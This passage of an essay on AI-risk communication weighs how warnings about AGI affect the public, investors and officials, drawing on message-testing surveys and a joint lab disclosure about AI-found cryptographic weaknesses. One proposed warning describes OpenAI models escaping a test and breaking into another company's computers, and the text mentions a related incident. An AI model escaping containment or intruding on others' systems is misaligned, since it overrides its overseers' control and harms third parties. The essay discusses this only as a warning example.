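Some campaigners would rather talk about something other than existential risk. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, he and his colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

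Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete harms and use the resulting demand for regulation to reduce the larger risks too.

The method ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One badly written message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident.

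Other evidence also suggests that believing in the danger isn't enough to make people act. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all those polled named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A warning about chatbots harming children doesn't point to any military advantage. A warning about job losses is more likely to attract investors, because companies might pay for AI that can replace their staff. But neither warning is about AGI. Someone who starts with children's chatbots and stops there tells the truth but leaves out the main danger, and a government could fix the chatbots while racing for superintelligence.

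Engagious's most successful script began with everyday harms, such as those to jobs and privacy and from data centres, moved on to Hugging Face, then to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation. This order probably makes extinction easier to believe, but it also makes the message longer, so someone repeating it could easily stop before the end.

### Asking for something specific

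People's response to a warning also depends on whether they think anything can be done. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article increased people's perception of the risk the most, with 9% of its readers rating existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to want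 it, and they found the frightening article less credible than the others.

The study used only one article of each type, so something other than tone could explain the results. Roniger called the study "highly imperfect" and found it hard to base solid recommendations on it. All three articles also explained that future AI might become extremely powerful, so the study can't show what happens when a warning leaves that out.

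A warning that includes a request gives people something to do other than race. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. In the survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and the survey didn't explain how an off switch would work. But Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

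Support for a policy depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner who wants a ban would do better to compare it with no regulation than with safety standards.

A request to be careful seems to appeal to the public more than a request to win. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations from well-known people without naming them. Only 35% agreed with David Sacks that the country must do everything it can to help its companies win, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate "moral discernment". The quotations differ in many ways, and moral discernment is easier to agree with than a policy, but most respondents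 still did not agree with Sacks's argument for racing.

But some requests encourage competition. Engagious's list included stronger export controls on AI chips, which China could see as part of the race. Some conservative men in the groups feared that American regulation would leave China unrestrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Asking for an international agreement therefore answers an objection that a purely domestic request would raise.

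A warning that asks people to act can also lead them to buy more AI. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). They asked everyone to strengthen their defences and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), pointed out that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. This may be good advice, but the obvious way to follow it is to buy AI from the companies that signed.

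### Leaving out the details

A speaker could try to describe a danger without revealing what the AI can do. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They said the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move faster to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

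The statement still revealed a lot:

- AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. Anyone with a similar model now knows that the search is worth trying.
- Two companies succeeded separately, so a third could probably do it too.
- The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in badly written software, and they don't affect the American post-quantum standards. A rival therefore has a better idea of where to look.
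- Both companies had planned to upgrade their own systems several years from now and will now finish in the first half of 2027. That is a better guide to how worried they are than the reassuring language.
- The American government heard about the weaknesses before foreign governments did, at least as far as the public knows.

Much of this would interest Bostrom's adversary, who mainly wants to know which avenues are worth exploring. A foreign intelligence agency could also infer that its American counterpart might know how to read traffic that others still think is secure. The companies added that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A government could use this argument for continuing research to justify a race.

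Leaving out the details didn't keep people calm either. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for an immediate move to the new standards, also without naming the weak algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the "increasingly dire speculation" that arose in the absence of details. People online feared that someone had broken the most widely used forms of encryption and that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared in the days before the joint statement. An American official reassured people that they didn't have to hoard food.

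The secrecy was probably still right. Naming the algorithms might have helped attackers, and organisations could start upgrading without knowing exactly what was wrong. Anthropic published much more when it had less to hide. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two algorithms, a new signature scheme called HAWK and a reduced version of a common cipher, and described how to attack them. Neither attack affected any system in use.

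AGI has no equivalent of the new cryptography standards. A government that hears a vague warning about superintelligence can't install an update, so it has to decide whether to believe the warning, and it needs the missing details to do that. The NSA's support also made the cryptography warning easier to believe, whereas a speaker who warns about AGI and won't explain why may sound like they're selling something.

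Staying silent to avoid giving anyone ideas made sense for Frisch and Peierls, who thought a rumour might be enough to help a German scientist. It makes much less sense when presidents talk about superintelligence on television and companies have to talk about their models' power to sell them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models weren't too risky. If the people who worry about AGI stopped talking, investors and officials would still hear about the prize but less about the danger.

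### One warning in four versions

Suppose a scientist plans to say: "AGI will be the most powerful technology in history, and it could wipe out humanity." A voter may find this frightening but abstract. An investor hears a reason to buy shares, and a defence official hears a reason to be first. The scientist could say one of these things instead:

- **Builder as victim:** "Nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. Whoever builds one, including us, will probably lose control of it, and everyone could die."
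- **Added risk:** "Every new project to build such an AI is another chance of losing control of one. If we join the race, we put ourselves in more danger."
- **Incident:** "OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. Companies are building more capable models and can't promise that those will stay contained."
- **Request:** "Nobody should build AI smarter than people until they can show that they can control it. The United States and China should agree on how to check."

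Nobody has tested these versions, so the judgements in the table are guesses based on the evidence about each audience.

| Version | Public | Investors | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder as victim | Easy to repeat, though some will think of *The Terminator* | Little effect, because money in the bank is no use after extinction either | Removes the prize for those who believe it, but some will trust their own engineers |
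| Added risk | Hard to follow, and many will remember only that there is a race | Almost irrelevant, because one person's shares add hardly any risk | Addresses their actual decision, if joining really would add much risk |
| Incident | Probably the most convincing | Suggests lawsuits and new rules, but also sales of security software | Good evidence, though they may see a hacking tool or one careless company |
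| Request | Popular, especially if the alternative is no regulation | Could lower share prices if they expect governments to act | Offers an alternative to racing and deals with the rival |

The best message for officials probably combines the request with a warning that whoever builds AGI would lose control of it. An official who hears only the warning may still worry about a rival who doesn't believe it, while one who hears only the request may think it means giving up something valuable. For the public, describing the incident and then making the request is closest to what worked for Engagious.

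Investors are the hardest audience to influence with words. They sold chipmakers' shares in September when a slowdown seemed possible, and bought Anthropic's in November despite a prospectus that mentioned extinction. A warning is unlikely to change what they pay for shares unless it makes them expect rules or delays.

A speaker usually can't give each audience a different warning, because investors can see a speech to voters within minutes. So the scientist should avoid the original sentence even in front of a friendly crowd.

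### Objections to careful wording

A warning can mislead people by leaving out the upside. Suppose the scientist privately thinks that whoever builds AGI would have a 40% chance of controlling it. The builder version is then honest in saying that the builder would "probably" lose control. It would be dishonest if the scientist thought the chance of control was 90%. So careful wording can't settle the disagreement about how hard alignment is, and somebody who thinks alignment is fairly easy can't truthfully use Karnofsky's message to discourage racing.

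But honesty doesn't require the scientist to mention the prize in every sentence. A speaker can describe AI's benefits for medicine without describing how it could let one country dominate the world. If an official asks what AGI would do for its owner, the scientist should answer. The official will hear about it from the companies anyway, and would trust the scientist less for having hidden it. The scientist may have less to hide from the public. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

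Another objection is that listeners will infer the prize whatever the speaker says, since something that could kill everyone must be powerful. Jungherr and colleagues found a link between seeing AI as risky and supporting military AI, which fits this idea, though their survey couldn't show that one caused the other.

Hou and colleagues have some evidence against the objection. In a separate part of their experiment, 97 people answered questions before and after reading a "Doomsday" packet of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The packet made AI's power clear, and one passage compared it to nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed the average view of AI's effect on society as if it hadn't. For faith in safety testing, the same ratio was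 37.

But readers didn't seem to become more impressed with AI's abilities. Hou and colleagues combined the answers to six questions about whether AI would match or replace human workers, including doctors and teachers, and whether people would prefer it. The results were about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect on these views as if it had one. People can apparently become more afraid of AI without deciding that it is better at everything.

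This is only a partial answer, because treating patients is a different ability from defeating an army, and readers weren't asked whether they wanted their country to build AI first. The packet's effect on worries about losing control was also inconclusive. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will automatically learn about control from a text about doom.

The most serious objection is that nobody has measured how any of these wordings affects the wish to race for AGI. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, Roniger asked about regulation and a pause, and Engagious asked about safety rules. The closest test is still the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, where a warning about the risks of an arms race was the only message that clearly reduced support for military investment in AI. The paper suggested trying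 longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, explaining that American investment in military AI would make cooperation with China less likely.

All these studies also tested members of the public, and most tested only Americans. A message that convinces conservative voters may not interest a military general.

A better experiment wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could give each of the four versions to a few hundred people and ask them to explain it from memory to someone who hasn't read it. The second person would write down what the danger is, who would suffer from it, and whether their own country should try to build AGI first.
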